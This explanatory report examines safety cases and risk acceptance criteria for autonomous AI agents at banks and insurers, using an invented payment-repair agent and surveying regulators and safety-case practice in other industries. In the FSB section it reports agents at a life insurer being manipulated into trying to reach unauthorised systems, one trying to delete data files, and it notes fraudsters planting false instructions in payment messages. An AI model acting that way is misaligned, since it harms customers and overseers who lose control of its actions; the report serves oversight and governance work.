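# Safety cases and risk acceptance criteria for autonomous AI agents in regulated firms

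## Safety cases, acceptable risk and AI agents in regulated firms

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The practice developed in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where one failure can kill many people. At a bank or an insurer, the worst failures send money to the wrong accounts or lock customers out of their own. Until recently, a person or a fixed program carried out nearly every action that could cause such a failure. Financial firms are now starting to hand some of those actions to AI agents, and someone at the firm must be able to justify this in terms that a board can approve and a supervisor can examine in detail.

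### What makes a system an agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and takes actions through software tools with limited human direction. For example, a bank's computers may stop a payment because the account number is one digit short. A fixed program can repair it only if a programmer foresaw that fault and wrote a rule for it. Otherwise the payment goes to a clerk. A chatbot can tell the clerk what probably went wrong, but the clerk still has to make the repair. An agent can look up earlier payments to the same payee, find the full number, check that the name matches, correct the record and send the money. It plans these steps itself and may take different ones to repair the next payment.

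The line between agents and chatbots is fairly clean. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, draw it at the tools: an agent's calls to other software change something in the world. (Hsu used to be the acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. The paper is a working draft from MLCommons, a non-profit that builds AI benchmarks.)

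The distinction between agents and fixed programs is less clear. Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025) note in *The Next Wave Arrives*, a market survey for the US non-profit FinRegLab, that trading bots have for years bought and sold by themselves within set boundaries. Agents are new in that they work out their own steps, and may do so differently each time. The older machine-learning models that banks use to screen for fraud generally give the same output for the same input. A generative model samples from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different answers. Seeing an agent do a job correctly once therefore gives a bank little evidence that it will keep doing so.

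### How far financial firms have gone

The most quoted figure on agentic AI adoption comes from *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), which surveyed 628 organisations, 352 of them financial firms. Of the financial firms, 52% said they were actively adopting agentic AI. TechCentral (2026) reported the figure in June, alongside the news that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, was consulting on how firms should handle AI.

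The 52% "actively adopting" consists of 29 points from firms still piloting and 23 points from firms that had got further. Fintechs, the newer technology-led firms, were ahead of traditional institutions by 57% to 45%, and they raise the overall figure because they supplied 203 of the 352 answers. The answers are also getting old, as Digital Today dates the fieldwork to between October 2025 and January 2026.

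Another reason for caution is that firms do not agree on what "agent" means. Quick and colleagues note that people sometimes use the word for copilots and advice chatbots that cannot act on a user's behalf. In the Cambridge data, 53% of firms spent under $100,000 a year on AI but reported high maturity in generative and agentic AI. The Cambridge researchers suggest that ready-made tools from a provider are easier to adopt. That may be the whole explanation, or some firms may be counting chatbots as agents.

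OpenAI (2025), which supplies models to the US bank BNY, reported in December 2025 that 20,000 BNY employees were building agents on the bank's internal platform, Eliza, and that the platform supported over 125 live uses. Hsu and colleagues repeated the same figures in September 2026. Many of the tools OpenAI describes read and summarise, including one that cuts the legal review of a supplier contract from four hours to one. But BNY also has "digital employees", agents with their own identities and access rights, and one of their jobs is to validate payment instructions.

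Two other cases come second-hand from Hsu and colleagues. DBS, a Singapore bank, said in August 2026 that it had agents drafting corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. Stripe, a payments company, said in February 2026 that it was merging more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week after human review. Stripe's changes take effect only after that review, and a draft credit assessment also leaves the decision for later. The FSB's consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes similar caution across banking, with quick progress in operations and risk management and slower progress in front-office functions, where core financial decisions are made. An agent that moves customers' money with nobody approving each payment would go further than the DBS and Stripe examples.

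The FSB now warns that AI agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. In June it had suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees", but it dropped the idea from its final guidance of 15 October 2026, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The warning seems right. Banks know roughly what mistakes clerks make and have spent decades building checks around them. They have far less experience with agents, so those checks may miss the mistakes agents make.

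### An invented example: the payment-repair agent

A hypothetical bank uses an AI agent to correct and release held payments, which the bank's systems have stopped because some detail is missing or does not match. The agent releases 10,000 of these a month on its own. Each is limited to £5,000, the average is £800, and a cap stops the agent from releasing more than £100,000 in any hour of its ten-hour day. It also proposes 500 larger payments a month, averaging £20,000, which go out only after a person approves them. The payments it releases on its own total £8 million a month, or about £38,000 an hour and one payment every 75 seconds over roughly 21 working days. The cap allows a little over two and a half times that hourly amount, so if the agent ran at the cap all day and every payment was wrong, the bank could lose up to £1 million. The 500 proposed payments are under 5% of the total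 number but are worth £10 million, more than all the others together.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. In another invented example, a bank claims that a thief with one stolen card and its PIN cannot withdraw more than £300 in a day from its cash machines. The argument is that the bank's central computer holds the daily limit and must approve every withdrawal, so going from machine to machine does not get the thief more money. A machine that loses its connection pays out nothing. The evidence is the central computer's settings, a test in which staff tried to take £200 from two machines at the same moment, and a test in which they pulled out the network cable.

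Each item of evidence supports one step of the argument. Without the argument, nobody could connect the test results to the thief, and a case with no evidence would only be a promise. The claim can also be wrong, which is probably the hardest failure to notice. If the bank had claimed that a stolen card costs the customer at most £300 a day, every test would still pass, but the claim would be false because the thief can also use the card in shops.

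A claim about an agent can be too broad in more ways, because an agent can do more things. Hsu and colleagues propose standard wording in which the firm names how much the agent does on its own, the setting, the classes of action and the controls, and claims reliability only within those limits. Naming each one makes it testable. If the firm claims that a person approves every large payment, but the approval log shows someone clicking "yes" without looking, the claim is false regardless of what is in the procedure manual.

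### Appetite, criterion and residual risk

The definition of a safety case includes the words "safe enough", so a firm needs a way to decide what is enough. Three terms are used in making that decision, and people often confuse them.

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk a firm's board is willing to take to meet its aims. It covers the whole firm and tends to be broad. The invented bank's board might accept small, recoverable payment losses for faster service, but almost no risk of paying criminals.

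A risk acceptance criterion is much narrower. It is a limit, set in advance, that the firm uses to judge whether one system's residual risk is acceptable. For the payment-repair agent, one criterion might cap the amount of money that reaches wrong accounts in a month.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place. Here it includes the losses the bank should still expect, and the larger losses it could suffer on a bad day, with the £5,000 limit, the hourly cap and every other check running. The bank can estimate this risk, but can change it only by changing the agent or the controls.

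The board sets the risk appetite, and the firm derives the acceptance criterion from it. The firm then estimates the agent's risk through testing and monitoring and compares the estimate with the criterion. The order matters because a firm that estimates the risk first will be under some pressure to pick a limit that the agent already meets.

An average accuracy score is none of the three, although people often offer it first. Suppose tests show that the invented agent handles 99.5% of payments correctly, which leaves 50 wrong payments a month. The same score can go with very different losses. If the errors fall at random across payments of all sizes, about £40,000 a month goes astray, and some of it will come back. If they all fall on payments at the £5,000 limit, the figure is £250,000. The agent could also be perfect on routine repairs and wrong on all 50 payments where somebody has recently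 changed the payee's account details. Changing those details is a well-known way to steal a payment, so a large part of the money may be going to thieves.

The score counts errors but ignores how serious each one is. It also does not show what the board would tolerate, and if the testers ran the agent without its controls, it does not describe the system the bank will run. Setting a minimum score ("at least 99.5%") would give it the form of a criterion, but all three agents would pass. Hsu and colleagues address the problem with pass-or-fail conditions they call floors. An agent that fails one does not get their certificate of reliability, however good its average.

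### Regulated firms and their supervisors

Here, a regulated firm is one that needs a public authority's permission to do its business and remains under that authority's supervision. The FSB's consultation report covers banks, insurers, asset managers and trading firms, payment providers, and financial market infrastructures, which are the clearing and settlement systems that other firms rely on. "Fintech" is not a legal category, and only some fintechs hold a licence. Most companies that make AI models fall outside the definition, even when a bank cannot run its agent without them.

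Regulators and industry disagree about who answers for an agent's mistakes. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators put primary responsibility on the regulated firm, their most common answer, compared with 18% of industry respondents and 16% of AI vendors. Firms and vendors more often wanted to decide responsibility case by case. A bank planning an agent would be unwise to count on that approach, because the regulator has the enforcement powers.

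The UK has two main financial regulators under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The Prudential Regulation Authority oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority oversees how firms treat customers and markets. Both can demand documents, make a firm pay for an independent expert's review, restrict what it does, fine it, and, as a last resort, withdraw its permission to operate. They can also fine or ban individual managers. US banking agencies can order a bank to stop a practice, impose money penalties and remove its officers, and the European Central Bank can make a bank hold more capital. Supervisors generally do not have to wait for a loss before they step in. A supervisor could tell the invented bank to switch off the payment-repair agent because the bank gave poor answers about how the agent works.

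As of mid-October 2026, no financial regulator appears to require a safety case by name, though the evidence is indirect. The FSB's June draft lists twelve practices, including risk assessment, testing, human oversight and board direction, but not a safety case. Firms may choose which of the practices to draw on, and the FSB states that it does not mean to set an international standard. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) describes the October version as divided in the same way, with four practices for the whole organisation and eight for managing AI from inception to retirement.

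Hsu and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no published standard specifies how to state, in testable form, what a deployed agent may do and what contains it. They also note that the US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their revised guidance on model risk in April. If a rule required banks to write safety cases for agents, Hsu, a former acting Comptroller of the Currency, would probably know of it.

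Still, neither document was meant to look for the term, and confirming that no rule requires a safety case would take a search through the rulebooks of every country where a given bank operates. The reasonable working assumption is that a firm that writes a safety case for an agent does so by choice. It should expect a supervisor to judge the contents against whatever rules apply, and to give no credit for calling it a safety case.

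## Find the AI and model-risk rules that apply

The rules a supervisor will apply to an agent depend mainly on where the firm is licensed and what the agent does. In the European Union, they also depend on whether the firm built the system or bought it. For each text, the firm should check the consequences of not complying. A regulator can fine a firm for breaking a statute or a rule in its rulebook. It usually cannot fine a firm just for departing from guidance, but guidance shows how the regulator interprets its own rules, and a firm that departs from it will need a good reason. Most of what financial regulators have written about AI agents so far is guidance.

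### The United States

Model risk is the danger of losing money or making bad decisions by relying on a model's output. The main guidance on it for American banks was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to its bulletin of the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks need to rewrite any internal policy that still relies on SR 11-7.

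SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed-rule software not based on such theory. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too.

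Suppose the invented bank had an American arm of that size, and a machine-learning model there scored each held payment for fraud before the payment-repair agent saw it. The guidance would cover the fraud model but not the agent, which moves the money. It would also not cover the payment limit or the hourly cap, which stop payments, because both are fixed rules.

In the same footnote, the agencies still say that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for any tool outside the guidance, but they give no method for doing this. Another footnote, which probably matters more to a bank's lawyers, states that SR 26-2 is not enforceable and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The agencies can still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that come from managing model risk badly. That power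 comes from statute, so it applies even if a bank's agent is not a "model".

### A gap or useful freedom?

Some people will see the American exclusion of agents as a gap. For the fraud model, the agencies recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to force a change. They also say that validation generally comes before first use. SR 26-2 contains neither recommendation for the agent, which can do more damage. A bank and its examiner could disagree about whether the bank has tested the agent properly, with no shared text to settle the question.

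This freedom is arguably useful because traditional validation fits agents poorly. One of its main tools is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. That suits a model that predicts which borrowers will default, but an agent that looks up a payee, edits a record and sends money may take a different series of actions each time. A bank that validated the agent in the traditional way could produce extensive documentation and still know little about what the agent does when a fraudster plants a false instruction in a payment message.

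One way to test the two readings is to suppose that the agencies deleted the exclusion. Good practice would then be for the bank to list the agent in its model inventory, judge how much depends on it, monitor it in use and have independent experts challenge it. Those steps are sensible, and the bank can take all of them now. The bank would still have no figure for how much money the agent may misdirect, because the agencies set none for any model. It could also ignore the guidance without criticism, as it can for its fraud model.

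The exclusion therefore seems to matter less than either side would claim. There was no limit for it to remove, and it gives the bank little new freedom because the guidance was not binding. But the bank lacks an agreed account of how to test an agent well. A large bank can write its own. A smaller bank that buys its agent from a supplier is in a weaker position and would do well to follow the agencies' advice on purchased models. The agencies accept that a supplier may withhold the code, data or method, but still recommend that someone validate the product and that the bank monitor its results.

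SR 26-2 makes two other points worth borrowing. The agencies warn that an accurate model can carry high risk if the bank uses it for the wrong job. That risk is also the main reason to state an agent's operating boundary. The agencies advise banks to add up risks across models that share data or assumptions. If the invented bank ran three agents on one supplier's model, a fault in that model could affect all three at once, and separate assessments of each agent might miss this shared risk.

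The present position may change. In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. A request for information is a set of questions for public comment, and it often comes before new guidance. A bank should check the agencies' websites for the request before settling the format of its safety case, because the questions will show what the agencies are worried about.

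### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The FSB's twelve sound practices cover agents, unlike SR 26-2. They are voluntary, and the FSB notes that following them does not release a firm from its domestic legal duties. Four apply to the whole organisation: strategic direction and oversight, governance and accountability, AI risk management, and organisational adaptability. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the other eight, which apply to individual AI systems, as risk assessment, technology selection, data governance, explainability and transparency, performance management, human oversight, cyber security and third-party risk.

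The FSB published a draft on 10 June 2026 and took comments until 22 July. According to DIGIT, the final text of 15 October has more on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. CNA reported that the FSB strengthened the passages on agents because of the comments it had received, growing interest among firms, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

The most useful change for a firm writing a safety case is that the FSB's final text tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. It also calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. The draft already included human approval. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) described the June proposal as approval for high-risk actions, such as payments above a threshold. The change therefore looks like one of emphasis,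 but a firm could still fall short of it. The invented agent's only trigger is the amount of the payment, with a limit of £5,000. An £800 payment to an account whose details changed yesterday may well be riskier than a £20,000 payment to a supplier the customer has paid for years. If the bank took "risk-based" seriously, it would add a trigger for recently changed payee details.

The FSB's final text, as quoted by PYMNTS, warns that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. This helps explain why "synthetic employees", the comparison the FSB dropped, was a poor guide. A clerk's authority changes when a manager signs a form, but a developer can change an agent's authority by connecting it to another system, without the personnel department knowing. The bank should therefore approve an agent for a specific list of tools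 and set of instructions.

Two case studies from the Financial Stability Board (FSB) illustrate the risks and benefits of AI agents. In the first, which DIGIT describes from the final report, tests at a large life insurer showed that agents could be manipulated into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use, and one tried to delete data files. In the second, from the June draft, a large international bank built an agent that spots new fraud patterns and proposes rules to catch them. As a precaution, the bank's fraud analysts must approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. The FSB credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% between the first half of the 2025 financial year and the same half of 2026, though other changes at the bank or in criminals' behaviour could account for some of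 the drop.

In June the FSB noted that it had not written the practices to address the risks of frontier AI models, the most capable ones, though some would help (Orrick, 2026). Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* predicts that the practices will influence supervisors although they are not binding. That seems likely, since the FSB's members include national supervisory authorities. A bank that has skipped one of the twelve practices should be ready to explain why.

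### The United Kingdom

The invented bank works in pounds, so its home regulators are probably the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). Neither has a separate rulebook for AI, but their general rules apply whatever technology the bank uses, so the FCA could still investigate if the agent sent a customer's rent to a stranger. Buzzacott's *The FCA's approach to AI* lists the relevant chapters of the FCA Handbook, including SYSC 4 on how a firm organises itself, SYSC 7 on risk controls and SYSC 8 on outsourcing. The bank must also follow the Consumer Duty, which obliges firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and the rules that make named senior managers accountable.

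In March 2026 the FCA promised to publish examples of good and poor practice, after a parliamentary committee recommended it. It published them on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026), which contains 20 short case studies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026) notes that the FCA's publication covers AI from outside suppliers and AI embedded in other products, as well as tools a firm builds itself. A bank therefore has to consider an agent even if it arrived in a software update.

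The governance findings bear most on a safety case. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found firms that had put AI tools into use before deciding who was responsible for them, and whose staff had no clear way to raise problems. Other firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving a use of AI, and so had gaps in their records. The FCA's examples of good practice include a clear risk appetite for where the firm uses AI, and human oversight that is more than box-ticking. A safety case would answer much of this criticism if the bank finished it before launch, but writing one afterwards to justify an agent already in service would repeat the mistake.

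The FCA says that the publication creates no new expectations. That is true in law, but the examples show how the FCA thinks existing rules apply when a firm uses AI, and breaching those rules can lead to fines. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the regulator will ask for more as firms give AI more autonomy and come to depend on it. By that measure, the payment-repair agent would face some of the highest expectations, because it releases 10,000 payments a month without human approval.

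In a speech the same day, the FCA went further on agents. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports the FCA's view that agentic systems need "continuous, conditional assurance", and that firms must include significant AI failures and near-misses in their incident reporting. The FCA also plans a framework for agentic finance covering an agent's identity, the authority a person has delegated to it, who is accountable, and how it carries out transactions. Until that framework exists, the bank has to settle all four itself. Near-misses are harder to define than losses. If the hourly cap stops a run of wrong payments at £100,000, the cap has worked, but the FCA would probably still want to know what caused the errors.

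On 24 November the FCA added a web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), with expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator is most worried about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Some of these products may need FCA authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they develop. This matters most to technology companies that offer consumers a personal agent. The invented bank already has permission to operate, but it should keep this in mind if it sells its agent to other firms or lets customers instruct the agent directly.

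The PRA's main text on models is supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, which has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly. The PRA defines a model more broadly than the American agencies do, because it includes qualitative as well as quantitative output. A language model that reads a faulty payment record and writes a corrected one could therefore count as a model under the PRA's definition, even though the American agencies have excluded it. If the invented bank has an approved internal model for capital, it should assume that the statement applies, classify the agent and have someone independent validate it.

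### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law that classifies AI systems by use, and two of the uses it lists as high-risk are financial. The first is assessing a person's creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, except in systems that detect financial fraud. The second is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Providers of high-risk systems have duties that include managing risk, keeping technical documentation and designing for human oversight. Firms that use the systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee them and keep the logs. The Act has its own test for the risk that remains after these measures, which is relevant to where a firm sets its limits. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

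Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amending law to 27 July 2026 and gives two new starting dates. The duties for the listed uses, including credit and insurance, start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028 and will rarely concern a bank.

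Correcting and releasing a held payment is not on the list, so the invented agent would not be high-risk in the EU. The agents at DBS, the Singapore bank, draft credit assessments of companies, which the list does not cover either. If a bank in France used the same tool for personal loans, the tool would probably be high-risk, even if a loan officer made the final decision. The Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work for a person's assessment, but not if they profile people, which scoring a borrower will normally involve. The Act can also apply to a firm outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

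An agent can move into a high-risk use without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the invented bank's agent kept notes on customers whose payments often failed, and the lending team began using those notes to score loan applicants. The agent's work would be the same, but its output would now be used for a purpose on the EU's high-risk list. The bank should therefore record who receives an agent's output as well as what the agent may do. It should also check whether it has become a "provider", which has heavier duties. A bank generally becomes one if it builds a credit-scoring system on a bought-in model and puts it into service under its own name.

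### Singapore, Hong Kong, Canada and Australia

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published draft guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, which define AI to include generative AI and agents. MAS proposed that each firm keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact if it fails, its complexity, and how far the firm relies on it. The reliance test would raise the payment-repair agent's rating, because nobody approves most of what it does. MAS guidelines do not carry penalties, but how well a firm follows them can affect how risky MAS judges it to be. A firm in Singapore should check whether MAS has issued a final version before designing its safety case around the draft.

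Canada has taken the opposite course from the United States. Its banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has revised its model-risk guideline, E-23, to expressly include AI and machine-learning methods in the definition of a model. The revision takes effect on 1 May 2027. If a bank has branches in New York and Toronto, the same agent could be subject to model-risk guidance in Toronto but not in New York. The simplest solution is to meet the Canadian standard in both cities.

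The Financial Stability Board also cites guidance from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which issued high-level principles on AI to banks in 2019 and a circular on generative AI and consumer protection in 2024. In Australia, the most important binding text for an agent is probably CPS 230, the prudential regulator's operational risk standard, in force since July 2025. It does not single out AI, but it covers an agent that repairs payments because that agent is part of a bank's operations.

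### What each regime fixes and what it leaves open

| Regime | Legal force | What it fixes | What the firm must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 (April 2026) | Guidance; agencies can still act on unsafe or unsound practices | Good practice for statistical models and older machine learning | All controls on generative and agentic AI |
| FSB sound practices (October 2026) | Voluntary | Twelve topics, including triggers for human approval | Which practices to use and where to set each trigger |
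| UK: FCA Handbook and 2026 AI publications | Binding general rules; the AI examples are not binding | Duties on risk control, outsourcing, customer outcomes and accountable managers | How to meet those duties with an agent, and what counts as a near-miss |
| UK: PRA's SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations for banks with approved internal capital models | Five principles, including independent validation | How to classify the agent and which tests to run |
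| EU: AI Act | Binding; duties for listed financial uses start on 2 December 2027 | The list of high-risk uses, with documentation, logs and human oversight for each | Nearly everything for uses off the list, including payment repair |
| Singapore: MAS draft (November 2025) | Proposed guidelines | An AI inventory and a rating by impact, complexity and reliance | Where the rating bands fall and how strict the controls are in each |
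| Canada: E-23 (from May 2027) | Guideline | AI and machine-learning methods count as models | How risky each model is and how deeply to validate it |
| Australia: CPS 230 (from July 2025) | Binding | Duties on operational risk, whatever the technology | How an agent fits into those duties |

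## Learn from industries that already require safety cases

No financial rule settles who should write a safety case for an agent, who should accept it, or how to judge it. Regulators and companies in offshore oil, health software, railways and automated vehicles have had to answer these questions, and their answers differ a good deal.

In industries that require safety cases, someone has to show that they have understood all the relevant risks and dealt with them well enough. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a plan for a study, contrasts this risk-based approach with a compliance approach, in which people assume that a technology is safe if its maker followed the right technical standards. The British oil industry moved from compliance to the risk-based approach after a disaster.

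### Offshore oil and gas

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a 13-month inquiry and made 106 recommendations, as Vielvoye (1990) reported. He concluded that the night shift had started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. The platform's permit system was meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but the information did not reach the people in the control room.

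Until then, inspectors had enforced the same rigid regulations on every platform, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). A platform could meet every rule without anyone having worked out what might destroy that particular platform. According to HSE (the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator), Cullen's central recommendation was that the operator or owner of each installation should write a safety case and submit it to HSE for acceptance. Ministers put this into regulations in November 1992, which took effect on 31 May 1993. According to Baily's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (1996), the industry finished introducing the system in November 1995, and a safety case must be accepted before operations start.

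Ministers replaced the regulations in 2005 and again in 2015, the second time to implement an EU directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, HSE and the Secretary of State jointly accept safety cases.

HSE's test for accepting an offshore safety case is modest. Its guidance, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, says that HSE looks for the required information, a reasoned case for health and safety, and no obvious evidence that the operator is breaking the law on major accident hazards. HSE calls acceptance a matter of professional judgement and warns that it "does not mean that the installation is safe". The operator remains responsible because it knows the platform and can change it. Likewise, if a bank's board or supervisor reviews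 an agent's safety case and raises no objection, the managers who run the agent should not take this as proof of safety and should remain responsible for the agent.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which does not mean removing every risk. In court, the employer must prove that it met this duty. Engineers usually express the same duty as reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

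The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes largely from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road fell on him. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must therefore take a precaution even if the burden slightly outweighs the benefit.

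HSE set out figures to go with the duty in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). They concern one person's chance of dying from the activity in a year:

| Annual risk of death to one person | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable, except in unusual circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable only if the employer has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable |
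| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable; HSE will not usually press for more |

The limit for the public is stricter because members of the public did not choose the risk and earn nothing from it. HSE presents the figures as guidelines rather than law, and people sometimes misread them as targets. A worker's risk of 1 in 2,000 is tolerable only if the employer has also looked for further precautions and adopted every one whose cost is not grossly disproportionate.

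Suppose a platform has 100 workers, and a new fire wall would cut each worker's annual risk of death from 4 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The wall would prevent 0.02 deaths a year on average, or half a death over 25 years. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the wall is worth £1 million, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it if it cost more. HSE has never set a number for "gross" disproportion, but it has mentioned in its guidance a factor of about 3 for workers, and between 2 and 10 for the public depending on the level of risk. With a factor of 3, the operator should build the wall unless it costs more than £3 million.

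The operator estimates the risk, and a low estimate makes precautions look like poor value. An operator who put the original risk at 1 in 10,000 could appear to show that the wall was not worth building. The calculation is only as reliable as the hazard analysis behind it, which is one reason to have someone outside the project check the case.

### Health software in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two safety standards for software. DCB0129 applies to the companies that make it, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that put it into use. Both standards date from 2009 and their current versions were published in 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

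Makers and deployers of health software each need a clinical safety officer, a registered health or care professional who reviews the risks and signs off the system as safe to use. They also keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm a patient. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements for suppliers, the log must track each hazard from discovery through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, and record every update. The safety case report summarises the argument and the evidence.

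*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that a maker writes one safety case for its product and can reuse it with every customer, but each deploying organisation has to write its own. The same program can be safe in one hospital and dangerous in another. For example, a prescribing tool might send unusual doses to a pharmacist for checking, but one hospital might have no pharmacist at night, which the maker could not have known.

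The two cases are linked by what the NHS calls transferred controls, precautions that the maker relies on but the deployer has to carry out. A deployer has the right to ask for the maker's report so that it can find these controls and put them in place.

Usually nobody outside the hospital accepts its safety case. NHS England's safety group reviews suppliers' cases under some national arrangements, but no central body monitors compliance. Each organisation judges risks against its own criteria, typically using a grid of likelihood and severity.

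Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, asking how many of their digital tools had the two cases. Of the tools with usable data, 17.3% had both and 70.1% had no documented assurance. Only 13 organisations reported having both for every tool they used. A missing document does not prove that a tool is dangerous, and the organisations probably counted their tools differently, since some large trusts reported only three. But the gap is too wide for record-keeping alone to explain.

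The most likely reason is that a hospital can switch software on without a safety case, whereas an oil company needs its safety case accepted before it starts work. The legal duty is also weaker than Oskrochi and colleagues suggest when they describe the standards as legal requirements. NHS England explains that health bodies need only "have regard to" them for now. A change in the law in July 2025 allows for a duty to comply, and NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use it.

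### How the NHS applies the standards to AI note-taking

Many clinicians now use AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, updated in July 2026, requires a hospital, even in a pilot, to complete its own DCB0160 documents and check that the supplier has completed DCB0129.

Some of the hazards are new to health software. A tool might record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis, and a user might unintentionally prompt it to do something outside its intended purpose. NHS England's main control is that a clinician reviews and approves each output before anyone acts on it. It also tells hospitals to collect their own monitoring data rather than rely on the manufacturer's. The register of approved suppliers does not replace this work, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England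 makes only preliminary checks that their entries are complete.

On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) clarified which ambient voice tools are medical devices and so must meet stricter rules. According to a summary by the technology trade body techUK, *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), a tool that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review is not a medical device. A tool is a medical device if it supports diagnosis, or if it takes an action such as placing an order without a clinician's review.

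The Royal College of Physicians disagrees with where the MHRA drew the line. Its statement, *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, argues that a summary can steer a diagnosis because the software has already decided which details matter. The College also fears that regulators will treat similar tools differently depending on how their makers market them. The objection seems right, and it applies to banks. The payment-repair agent releases small payments itself and only proposes larger ones, so the MHRA's approach would put the two jobs on different sides of the line. But if the approver reads only the agent's own summary of a £20,000 payment, the agent has already made much of the decision.

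The NHS has not finished adapting the standards to AI. In 11 focus groups that NHS England ran in 2025, participants said the standards do not deal adequately with AI governance or frequently updated software, but they wanted the standards to stay mandatory. NHS England consulted on changes until September 2026.

### Railways in the European Union

The EU's railway rules leave more of the decision to the company and are more precise about how it must decide. Under Commission Implementing Regulation 402/2013, a company (the "proposer") that plans a change affecting railway safety must first judge whether the change is significant. It considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and how easily it could monitor or reverse the change. For a significant change, the proposer defines the system, identifies the hazards and shows that it controls each one. An independent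 assessment body checks this work and writes a report, and the proposer then declares that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. An authority must also authorise some changes, such as a new type of train.

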